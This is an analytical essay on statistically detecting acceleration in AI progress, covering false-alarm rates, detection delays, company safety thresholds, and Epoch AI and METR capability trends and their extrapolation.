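The probability that an alarm is right depends partly on how common real accelerations are, so a false alarm rate of 38% does not mean that an alarm is 62% likely to be right. Suppose that the pace doubles in 20 of every 100 periods an analyst might examine, and that the detector catches 90% of the doublings, a figure that does not come from the simulations. The detector then raises 18 correct alarms, and about 30 false ones in the 80 periods without a doubling. Only about 37% of its alarms are correct.

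In symbols, Bayes' rule gives

P(doubling | alarm) = 0.9p / [0.9p + f(1 − p)]

where p is the prior, the probability of a doubling before the alarm, and f is the false alarm rate. The table applies it to three priors.

| Prior | f = 5% | f = 14% | f = 38% | f = 54% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 42% | 21% | 16% |
| 20% | 82% | 62% | 37% | 29% |
| 50% | 95% | 87% | 70% | 63% |

The 5% column shows the false-alarm rate that most significance tests are designed to achieve. At the simulated average of 38%, an alarm roughly doubles a low prior, which is useful but far from proof. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since it lowers a 20% prior probability of a doubling to about 4% if the detector catches nine in ten doublings.

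A second source of evidence helps if its errors are independent of the first's. Two independent detectors that each raise false alarms 38% of the time would both raise one at the same time only 14% of the time. But the ECI and the time horizon rate many of the same models, so a model that scores well by chance can raise both measures at once.

### How long detection should take

A short calculation shows what determines the delay. Suppose an analyst knows the old slope and fits a new line to the models released since the break. If n releases are spread evenly over T years, and each score has an error with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the new slope is roughly

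SE = σ√12 / (T√n)

The formula comes from dividing σ² by the sum of the squared distances between the release dates and their average, which is about nT²/12, and taking the square root. With r releases a year, n is rT. The change in slope, Δ, then equals two standard errors when

T = [2σ√12 / (Δ√r)]^(2/3)

In an invented but plausible example, the noise is 2 index points, there are eight releases a year, and the pace rises from 8 points a year to 15. Δ is then 7, and T is 0.79 years, or about nine and a half months. Each row below changes one number.

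| Setting | Delay in months |
|---|---|
| As above | 9.5 |
| Noise of 1 point | 6.0 |
| Noise of 4 points | 15.0 |
| 16 releases a year | 7.5 |
| Pace rises to 22 points a year | 6.0 |
| Pace rises to 11.5 points a year | 15.0 |

Doubling the number of releases helps less than halving the noise, and small accelerations take much longer to find.

Even the estimate of nine and a half months is optimistic in most respects. The analyst then has only an even chance of a significant result, since the estimated slope is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. An 80% chance takes about a year. The calculation also assumes that the analyst knows the old slope exactly, that the date of the break is known, and that errors are independent and of constant size. Relaxing any of these assumptions would usually lengthen the delay. However, the calculation also lets the new line start anywhere,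 which makes the delay longer. Forcing the line to begin where the old one ended halves the standard error and cuts the delay to six months, but the analyst may then mistake a one-off jump in capability for a change of slope.

The simulated delay is shorter mainly because the simulated data are better. The example settings supply 60 models a year instead of eight, which cuts the delay by a factor of about 2. The noise is also half as large relative to the change in slope, which cuts it by a further factor of 1.6. With those settings the formula gives three months, close to what the simulations found. It also predicts that eight times the noise should make detection take four times as long, against a simulated figure of 4.1. (The match is a little generous, because the detector concentrates on frontier models, which are fewer than 60 a year.)

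The formula predicts that an eightfold rise in pace will be detected 3.7 times as fast as a doubling, because it changes the slope seven times as much, but the simulations found little difference. Noise may explain part of this disagreement. Two months of simulated releases contain ten models, and the slope of a line through them has a standard error of 0.33, almost as large as the 0.35 that a doubling would add. Noise alone would make the line look twice as steep about one time in seven, and a search over break dates gives several chances for this to happen. A detector that requires only a high ratio can therefore report a real doubling before the data justify it, and the same noise can make it report doublings that never happened.

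### A rule that requires five times the old pace

Several AI companies have promised extra safeguards if AI begins to speed up AI research, so the choice of detection rule affects when those safeguards apply. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) looked for a rule that would fit three of these companies' existing policies. OpenAI's policy refers to a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's refers to a doubling of the rate of progress. Google DeepMind's refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and gives no number.

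The proposed common threshold is progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. An auditor would take a company's latest frontier model and one released at least three months earlier, divide the gain in ECI by the time between the releases, and compare the result with a baseline slope. The baseline comes from a fixed period, either 2024 alone or 2018 to 2024. If the period moved forward with the data, a steady acceleration would keep raising the baseline, and progress might never reach the threshold.

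Anterola and colleagues applied the rule to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos scored 161, up from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5 about four and a half months earlier. That is a pace of 43.6 points a year, compared with a baseline of 16.4 from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ratio is 2.66, well short of 5.

This rule has the opposite fault to the simulated detector. Suppose each score has a standard error of 2 points. If the pace had not changed, random error would have to add about 16 points to a three-month gain to reach the threshold. That is nearly six times the standard error of the difference between two scores, so noise would almost never cause a false alarm. But a company whose pace doubled and stayed doubled would never reach the threshold, even after five years, when it would be five years ahead of its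 old trend.

Anterola and colleagues defend the high bar by showing that OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds can amount to the same extra progress. Doubling the pace for one year adds a year of progress at the old rate. So does a fivefold pace for three months, which adds four times the old pace for a quarter of a year. The arithmetic is right, but the two thresholds still don't detect the same accelerations. A rule that catches only the fivefold pace would miss a year-long doubling that produces the same extra progress.

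Because the rule uses two models instead of a fitted line, a single jump of about 20 points within three months would cross the threshold even if progress then returned to its old pace. A company could also time its releases to stay under the limit, so Anterola and colleagues suggest that outside auditors may need to see capability levels before release. They acknowledge that the rule is also backward-looking. Researchers build a new model without its help, so any speedup it brings will appear only in later models. Anterola and colleagues see this delay as a reason for every company to accept the rule as a minimum.

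The rule does not identify the cause of an acceleration, since more computing power could produce the same slope as automated research. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking data on compute and on benchmarks of AI research skill, but argue that faster progress may warrant extra precautions whatever its cause, because the other risks from AI would also grow faster.

### Anthropic's threshold: observed or expected

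A doubling is enough under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The July 2026 version sets two conditions for what it calls "dramatic acceleration":

- Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the baseline rate.
- Automation of research or engineering is a plausible source of much of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

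Doubling here means making two years of baseline progress in one year. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this, because progress may not grow in proportion to research input.

The baseline matters as much as the multiple. The April version, which Anterola and colleagues quote, compared progress only with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. By July, progress also had to be double the fastest rate the company had seen without such help over at least three generations of models. If progress had already sped up from 8 points a year to 15 for reasons other than help from AI, the new pace would have to reach 30 points a year rather than 16.

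Observation alone could hardly have shown whether Anthropic had crossed this threshold in late 2026. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That interval is strong evidence of some acceleration, but it includes values on both sides of 2. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the assessment alongside the policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

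According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic stated in a securities filing in early November that it had not found any current model to exceed the threshold. It also admitted that it had not always recognized significant acceleration promptly and might fail to do so again. In an amended filing on November 10, it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

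The declaration did not oblige Anthropic to stop training models. An earlier version of the policy had a binary trigger that would have required this, but the company dropped it in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the current policy, a model past the threshold counts as "highly capable". If Anthropic's public risk report on such a model omits information that an outside safety researcher would consider important, at least one external reviewer must see a version with almost nothing removed and publish an assessment.

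Anthropic also plans to log all critical development work, use AI to search the logs for threats, and pursue ambitious security projects. It recommends stricter standards for the whole industry, such as protecting models from theft by top-tier states, but does not promise to meet them alone. It commits to delaying development where necessary if it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close.

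### Limits on log-perplexity

A rule that limits the level of capability does not require estimating a growth rate. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and not cross the first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Under the proposal, the industry would still have to settle both the first limit and the milestone.

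OpenAI expects new "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity on its main evaluation text, the company's own code, reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Its models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. The company acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which values, and that it does not know what the next ones will be. The argument for a limit near 0.70 is therefore that unpredictable new abilities are expected there, although no specific danger at that value is known.

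Log-perplexity averages the error over many tokens, so chance should affect it much less than it affects a difference between two slopes. A developer can also measure it during training or when pretraining ends, without waiting for several more releases. A level limit still works if progress never accelerates, and a sudden acceleration only means that models reach the limit sooner.

The measure itself is the weak point. OpenAI names four problems:

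- Developers train and test on different text, so one company's 0.70 is not another's.
- Predicting text is not a task anyone cares about for its own sake.
- Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its log-perplexity.
- Nobody knows how far log-perplexity can fall, and near the floor a small drop may mean a large gain in ability.

The third problem is the most serious for a safety limit. A developer could comply with the limit and still make its models much more capable through methods applied after pretraining. A common test text would at least partly fix the first problem, but not this one.

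### False alarms against late detection

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what people do in response to an alarm. If a needless response does 1 unit of harm and failing to respond to a real doubling does L units, responding is worthwhile when pL is greater than 1 − p, where p is the probability of a doubling. In the earlier example, with a prior of 20%, an alarm from the simulated detector raised p to 37%, so responding is worthwhile if L is above 1.7. When there was no alarm, p fell to about 4%, so responding is worthwhile only if L is above 25.

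The detector should therefore change a decision only when L is between about 2 and 25. Someone who considers a missed acceleration fifty times as bad as a needless response should respond without waiting for an alarm, while someone who considers the two about equally bad should not respond even when the alarm sounds. Much of the disagreement over thresholds is probably about L, which better statistics cannot settle.

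Since 1 unit can have very different effects, one rule need not govern every response. An external review or better logging does little harm if the acceleration turns out to be noise, so a detector that is wrong more often than right can justify either. Halting training would do far more harm in that case, so it calls for better evidence. Anthropic similarly raises the possibility of pairing milder safeguards with earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

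Larger accelerations take less time to detect, but the index rises further above its old trend before they are detected. In the delay calculation, an increase in the growth rate from 8 to 15 points a year takes nine and a half months to detect, and by then the index is 5.5 points above its old trend. An increase from 8 to 22 points a year takes only six months to detect, but by then the index is 7 points above trend.

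Detection delay is the main argument for acting on forecasts. If a security project takes a year and starts after a nine-month detection delay, it finishes 21 months after the acceleration began. Public data add a further delay because companies use their models internally before releasing them. METR made a related criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, saying the company's argument missed the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. METR recommended reporting more leading indicators. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR later concluded the public version of the August report understated the acceleration then under way.

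Forecasts can also help interpret an alarm. Good evidence that automated research will soon speed up progress raises the prior probability of a doubling. If that prior is 50% instead of 20%, the same noisy alarm implies a 70% chance of a doubling instead of 37%. But a forecast's false alarm rate is unknown unless the forecaster has a track record, and there are few past cases of AI accelerating its own development from which to build one.

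A company allowed to act on its expectations also has more discretion than one bound by a published score. It can declare an acceleration early out of caution, or find reasons to expect none. Outsiders may be unable to tell which it is doing, since the best evidence is confidential. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that disclosing what drives the speedup would help others go faster. That reason does not obviously apply to the forecast itself, since a company could publish the pace it expects, with a date and an interval, without revealing how it plans to achieve it.

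## Public capability scores: the 2024 acceleration

The best-documented change in the rate of progress in public data came in 2024. Epoch AI dated it by fitting a hinge regression to the record scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and METR's time horizon also began to grow faster around that time.

### Epoch AI's hinge regression

Epoch AI began with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The public index leaves out models from before 2023 because they have few benchmark scores. To get a longer series, the analysts admitted early models with as few as three scores. They then kept only the 17 models that had set a record when they came out.

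Next they searched 5,000 possible break dates for the best-fitting hinge, leaving out the first and last tenth of the period.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the break | April 8, 2024 | March 17, 2023 to August 19, 2024 |
| Slope before it | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after it | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |

The intervals come from a bootstrap that draws models at random from the dataset, with repeats, and refits everything each time. The intervals for the two slopes don't overlap, which is good evidence that the pace rose. How much it rose is far less certain, with a plausible range from a 30% increase to a tripling. The interval for the date is 17 months long.

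Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024. On their scale, the frontier rose by 0.352 a year before the break and 0.689 a year after it, a ratio of 1.95. They used the same kind of regression on scores from Epoch AI's own collection. The agreement between the two analyses shows that the result holds under small changes in method, but it is hardly independent confirmation.

### A line, a hinge or a curve

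Epoch AI compared the hinge with a single straight line. The AIC was 48.8 for the line and 43.6 for the hinge, and the BIC was 50.4 for the line and 47.0 for the hinge, so both criteria favor a break. Removing the penalties for extra coefficients shows how far the hinge lowers the residual sum of squares (RSS). The hinge has two more coefficients than the line, and AIC charges 2 for each, so

17 × ln(RSS of line / RSS of hinge) = (48.8 − 43.6) + 4 = 9.2

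The ratio is e^(9.2/17), or about 1.7. The BIC values give the same answer.

That ratio gives an F statistic of about 10. The 5% critical value would be 4.6 if the analysts had chosen April 8, 2024, in advance. But they searched for the date, and the critical value for a search this wide is between 8.7 and 9.7 in Andrews's table, so 10 only just exceeds it. Those values are only a rough guide for 17 records whose errors may be correlated. A correlation of 0.1 between neighboring errors would lower F to about 8.

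The small-sample correction to AIC also weakens the evidence for the hinge. Epoch AI converted its AIC difference of 5.2 into an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favor of the hinge. The correction reduces the difference to 1.6 and the ratio to about 2.

Epoch AI also drew 2,000 random resamples of the 17 records. The hinge had the better AIC in 90% of them and the better BIC in about 80%. This suggests that the preference for the hinge does not depend on one or two AI models. The resampling doesn't give a false alarm rate, because every resample comes from the same bent series.

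They acknowledged that they had not compared the hinge with a smooth curve, but their published scores allow a rough comparison. The table below adds a quadratic, whose slope rises steadily, and repeats all three fits without the three earliest records. The break falls on April 8, 2024, in both rows.

| Records used | RSS, line | RSS, quadratic | RSS, hinge | Slopes of the hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
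| All 17 | 237 | 180 | 138 | 8.3, then 15.5 |
| The 14 from GPT-3.5 onward | 216 | 70 | 33 | 4.5, then 16.0 |

With all 17 records, the corrected AIC is nearly the same for the quadratic (49.4) and the hinge (49.1), so the pace may have risen gradually, from about 6 points a year to 16, with no break.

The second row, by contrast, excludes Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG, all released in December 2021 or January 2022. Without them, the hinge fits far better than either alternative, and the new slope is 3.6 times the old one, above the top of Epoch AI's interval. Choosing which models to drop after seeing the data is risky for the same reason that choosing a break date is. But there is good reason to distrust these three scores, since the uncertainty interval for Megatron-Turing NLG alone is 33 points wide.

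The difference comes from the timing of the individual records. The top score rose by 15 points in the first 14 weeks, up to GPT-3.5, and then by only 8 in almost two years. GPT-4 held the record for most of a year before Claude 3 Opus beat it by less than a point. The old pace of 8.3 points a year is therefore the average of a fast period and a slow one, and some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 is the end of the slow period. Catching up doesn't explain all of it, because the effect would have faded, and the top score kept rising quickly until the end of 2025.

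The index very probably sped up, but estimates of how much and how suddenly depend on a few old models that nobody measured well.

### METR's trend and its revision

When Kwa and colleagues first reported a seven-month doubling time, they also noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling about every four months. The faster estimate was based on only a handful of models.

In January 2026, METR revised its task list, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The doubling times changed as follows.

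| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two columns cover mostly the same models, so the faster growth comes mainly from the new tasks. On those tasks, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. From the first GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon doubled every 188 days by the old estimates and every 148 days by the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

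The top row stayed the same partly because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and reused their old horizons. Combining old and new estimates can change the apparent growth rate. GPT-4's estimated horizon fell while GPT-3.5's did not change, so growth between them looks slower than before and growth after GPT-4 looks faster. METR noted that the combined series was slightly less straight than the old one.

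However, the speed-up still appears in the old estimates, which don't include the new tasks. In those estimates, the record rose sevenfold in 21 months, from 5.4 minutes with GPT-4 to 39 minutes with o1. It rose sevenfold again in just over 11 months, to 4.8 hours with Claude Opus 4.5.

The first sevenfold increase took almost twice as long as the second, even though it also lay mostly in the range that Nguyen and Fithian found unusually easy to cross. Their correction would therefore make the later acceleration larger and make progress in 2023 and 2024 look slower, much like the lull in the ECI.

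### Whether the two series corroborate each other

Epoch AI fitted the same kind of hinge to METR's time-horizon data and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. That increase is within the 90% interval for the ECI's acceleration. The date is two months after the ECI's interval for the break ends, but the date of the time-horizon break must be uncertain too.

Ho and colleagues provide a formula for converting their capability score into a time horizon:

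horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

A slope of 0.352 a year then corresponds to a doubling every 6.4 months, and a slope of 0.689 to a doubling every 3.3 months. These are close to METR's doubling times of seven months for the long-run trend and three to four months since 2024.

The two series rate largely the same models, so their agreement is not strong confirmation. Both slowed when no company released a much better model than GPT-4 for a year, and both recovered when releases resumed.

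Even the close fit between the two series is only weak evidence for the break, because two series that both rise for years will be highly correlated whether or not they bend at the same time. A straight line over time, with no bend, accounts for 94% of the variation in the 17 ECI records.

Both series also face Gregory Lewis's objection that capability has no good y-axis. But he worries most about changes in the range of ability that new benchmarks cover, and these would not bend METR's series in the same way as the ECI, since METR tests models on one task list at a time. An arbitrary scale could explain both bends only if two quite different scales were distorted at about the same level of capability, which is possible but would be a coincidence that needs an explanation.

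The choice of tasks is a more plausible source of distortion in both series. Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks probably lean toward mathematics and reasoning, and METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A computer can check the answers to nearly all of them. If AI companies began training their models more heavily on such problems in 2024, both series would have accelerated, but ability at other work might have improved no faster than before.

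*How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original data had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the horizons of the leading models of 2025 fell, and that the topics of those tasks were public. A company could raise its models' horizons by training on similar skills, even without meaning to. Nathan Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the tasks are so contrived, and the human testers so few and unrepresentative, that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

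Witkin's criticism is a good reason not to read a four-hour horizon as four hours of a real job. It matters less when comparing growth rates, because using artificial tasks in both 2023 and 2025 doesn't by itself change the growth rate between those years. But training aimed at artificial tasks would change it if that training intensified over the period.

The two series also diverge at times. In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview topped METR's chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, which some observers took as a sign of a sudden leap. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model was not far off trend on the ECI, which covers a broader range of skills. The horizon was a poor guide by then, and METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours on the same day it added the model. The two series agree best up to about the end of 2025, while METR still had enough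 tasks that were too hard for the leading models.

### Candidate causes

Epoch AI says the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a growing emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. But OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024, five months after the estimated break and more than three weeks after the end of the estimate's 90% interval. Ho and colleagues also note that the break they found came several months before reasoning models took off.

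Fitting a hinge may account for part of the gap. A hinge cannot jump, so if scores rise suddenly, the best-fitting hinge tends to bend upward before the rise. The interval may also be too narrow. With all 17 records, the method that Hansen recommends gives an interval that includes September 12, because the F statistic for that date is 1.9, below the 3.1 threshold for ruling it out at the 10% level. Without the three earliest models, F is 14 and September looks too late.

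Some progress clearly came before reasoning models, as two non-reasoning models show. In May 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored four points more than GPT-4o, which was less than two weeks old. A month later, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached a time horizon of 19 minutes, about twice that of the best GPT-4 model from the previous November.

The later records fit the theory better. According to Ho and colleagues, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in February 2025 without reasoning training, scored 137.2 on the ECI. If the frontier had continued to rise at 8.3 points a year after April 2024, it would have reached 136.8 by then, but o1 had already scored 142.3. By this comparison, models without reasoning kept to the old trend and reasoning accounts for the rest. With the flatter old slope of 4.5 points a year, GPT-4.5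 would be more than four points above trend, and something besides reasoning must have helped.

Reinforcement learning could also explain which skills improved most. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) describe large gains during 2025 in areas where answers are easy to verify. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take experts hours or days, rose from about 10% to about 25% in less than a year. They say the gains came largely without larger training runs, which counts against sheer scale as the cause. However, this evidence is from 2025, so it can't settle what happened in the spring of 2024.

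Another possible explanation for the acceleration is inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it answers. Reasoning models use much more of it, and neither Epoch AI's measure nor METR's lowers a model's score for using more. Epoch AI's table lists GPT-5 at its "high" setting and Claude Opus 4.5 with 32,000 tokens of thinking, and METR checks that each agent had a large enough token budget.

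A single move to longer thinking should produce a level shift. For the trend to stay steeper, companies would have to keep raising the budget, or models would have to keep getting better at using it. From o1 in December 2024 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the record rose by 11.7 points, or 12.7 a year. That is slower than the 15.5 of the full fit but still well above 8.3, so the arrival of reasoning models was probably both a jump and a change of slope. (The calculation uses only two scores, and an error of 3 points in either would change it a good deal.)

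Public scores can't divide the credit any further. Reasoning, reinforcement learning and heavy use of inference compute mostly arrived together, in the same models.

### When the tests are too easy

Recent time horizons are much harder to interpret than those of 2024. By Lee's figures, the horizon doubled twice in the six months from GPT-5, at about 3 hours, to Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours. But the interval for Opus 4.6 is wide. Its lower end implies a doubling about every eight months, slower than the original trend, and its upper end implies one about every six weeks. Lee concludes that nobody can tell from this chart whether the latest acceleration is real or a statistical artifact. In January 2026, before Opus 4.6 came out, Thomas Kwa warned in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

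Opus 4.6 failed so few of the long tasks that small decisions about the analysis matter greatly. In a March note from METR (2026), Alexander Barry tests several of these decisions.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizons of recent models |
|---|---|
| Removing a mistaken penalty from the curve fit | Up to 20% lower |
| Using other reasonable success curves | Up to 35% lower |
| Capping all task lengths at 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower |
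| Correcting for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, with a range of 0% to 60% |
| Using only private tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most others |

METR has made the first change permanently; the others are experiments. The reductions overlap, so they can't be added together, and Barry found that estimates based on reasonable choices generally stay within the published intervals. But nearly every change lowers the latest estimates, and most affect older models less. Errors like these make the end of the curve too steep, which looks the same as an acceleration.

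Errors in task lengths can inflate the scores of stronger models more than those of weaker ones. METR timed people successfully on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Barry calculates that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. With lengths this uncertain, the tasks listed as longest are disproportionately ones whose lengths were overestimated. A model that solves a four-hour task labeled as ten hours gets credit for ten, while weaker models don't benefit from the error because they fail such tasks.

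A few tasks can substantially change a model's measured horizon. When Barry left out the tasks that METR had published, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Four machine-learning tasks caused almost all of the drop, including one that Opus 4.6 completed every time after Opus 4.5 had always failed it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry considers the high scores legitimate. But with a 7-hour horizon for Opus 4.6, the doubling time since GPT-5 would be nearly five months instead of three.

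Saturation can also hide an acceleration, because scores near the maximum have little room to rise. The ECI has a milder version of this problem. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because so few models do well on them. The latest models' scores may therefore change when stronger models are released.

### The pace in late 2026

METR updated the trend in November 2026 (Kinniment et al.). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

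A doubling every 3.6 months is slower than the 2.9 months (89 days) in the January revision, but METR has changed its tasks again, so the difference does not mean that progress has slowed. The original tasks also gave 3.6 months for models since 2024. The exponential trend has continued, and a new task list alone can produce differences as large as those between the recent estimates.

The update also supports the suspicion that progress has accelerated most where answers are easy to check. According to Newsroom America, models remained worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to this kind of work because success is hard to define or slow to confirm.

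The ECI has also kept its faster pace. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Epoch AI puts the frontier's growth at 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year for its tracked frontier models since August 2025. Both are close to the 15.5 points a year that Epoch AI estimated for the period after April 2024. The two versions may not be directly comparable, but neither shows the overall pace doubling again. Individual companies may still have breaks in their own trends.

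## Extrapolating the curves and checking them against later data

An analyst forecasts from a trend by choosing a type of curve, fitting it to past scores, and reading off its value at a later date. Noise in the scores makes the fitted coefficients uncertain, and the resulting error grows the further the forecast goes beyond the data. The choice of curve is usually the bigger risk, because two curves can nearly match over the years with data and diverge soon afterward.

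### Three continuations of one series

Suppose the leading model's time horizon, measured every six months, has been 1, 2, 4.2, 8.4, 16.5 and 35 hours. Each curve in the table comes within 10% of all six values.

| Curve | At the last measurement | Six months later | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on a logarithmic scale, doubling every six months | 32 hours | 64 | 128 | 512 |
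| Bent, doubling until the fifth measurement and then growing 2.4-fold every six months | 38 hours | 92 | 221 | 1,274 |
| Logistic, with a ceiling of 128 hours | 32 hours | 53 | 77 | 111 |

After two years, the three forecasts range from under three working weeks to more than seven working months. A precise measurement after six months would already favor one of them, but a confidence interval as wide as METR's for Claude Opus 4.6 could easily include all three.

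The logistic forecast depends on a ceiling that the data hardly constrain. The formula is

h = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where L is the ceiling, m is the date of the midpoint and k is the early growth rate. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 beside it hardly matters, which leaves

h ≈ L·e^(−km)·e^(kt)

Well before its midpoint m, a logistic curve with ceiling L and growth rate k is nearly exponential. Early data can determine k and the product L·e^(−km), but not L and m separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later gives almost the same early curve.

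The curve falls short of that exponential by the fraction h/L, which is 1% when the horizon is at 1% of its ceiling, 10% at a tenth and 50% at the midpoint. A slightly higher k offsets much of the shortfall. In the example, the 128-hour ceiling fits if the early growth factor is 2.12 instead of 2. Ceilings of 1,000 hours and a million hours also fit to within 10%, but a 64-hour ceiling does not. The six measurements therefore set a minimum for the ceiling but no maximum. Past the midpoint the gains shrink, and how fast they shrink then shows how much growth is left.

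### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

A curve with more coefficients nearly always fits the past better, so Epoch AI compared curves by how well they predicted scores they had not yet seen. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML. The eight candidates, from slowest to fastest growth, were:

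1. a single straight line
2. two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
3. a line with at most one break
4. a line whose slope rises with the logarithm of time
5. a quadratic
6. a power law
7. an exponential
8. a hyperbola

For the time horizon, which is already on a logarithmic scale, an exponential means that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

Epoch AI tested the candidates with an expanding window. The analysts fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, initially June 2024 for the ECI, and measured its errors on later data. They then added one observation and repeated the process. They had chosen in advance to judge the curves mainly by their error over the next six months, but also checked the error on the next observation alone and over three, nine and twelve months.

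Epoch AI then tested whether the best-performing curve kept its lead when some of the data was left out. It left out one model at a time for series with one point per model, and a single block containing a tenth of the data for daily series. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials was added to the list of best performers. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

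Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures, and the separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best across those three. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

A single straight line best described progress on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on such conditions. It also warns that the three accelerating measures cover mainly programming and mathematics, so the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check. The WeirdML result does not confirm that limit, because the benchmark's short record before reasoning models makes a change in the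 growth rate hard to detect.

Because the forecasts overlap, they provide less evidence for ranking the curves than their number suggests. The period from June 2024 to April 2026 contains only three full six-month periods that don't overlap. The winning curve also benefits from hindsight, because nobody could have drawn its separate line for reasoning models in June 2024, before OpenAI released o1-preview that September. Testing on later data guards against fitting noise, but it can't correct for choosing the candidate curves after seeing what happened.

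None of the eight curves levels off toward a ceiling, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether growth will end soon. It is more useful for showing that progress sped up than for predicting progress in 2027.

### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has a time-horizon curve that bends upward even on a logarithmic scale. One argument for such a curve is that better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI sooner. Another is that an AI system able to do any task a skilled person can do, however long, would have no finite horizon. An exponential is finite at every date, so anyone who expects such a system must expect the horizon to eventually grow faster than an exponential. This second argument is not evidence that the faster growth has already begun.

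Such growth is hard to recognize early on. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40, months. Yet the first three doublings take 10.8 months, compared with 12 at a constant rate. The difference is clear by the tenth doubling, which is complete after 26 months instead of 40.

An early check went against the *AI 2027* scenario. When GPT-5 came out, tdo (2025) gave its 80% horizon as 25 minutes in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. A commenter replied that the scenario's curve reached four hours at the end of 2025, and called the gap strong evidence against it. Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours a few months after that date, a much shorter delay than the commenter expected. Part of the catch-up came from METR's new tasks, which raised the horizons of recent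 models.

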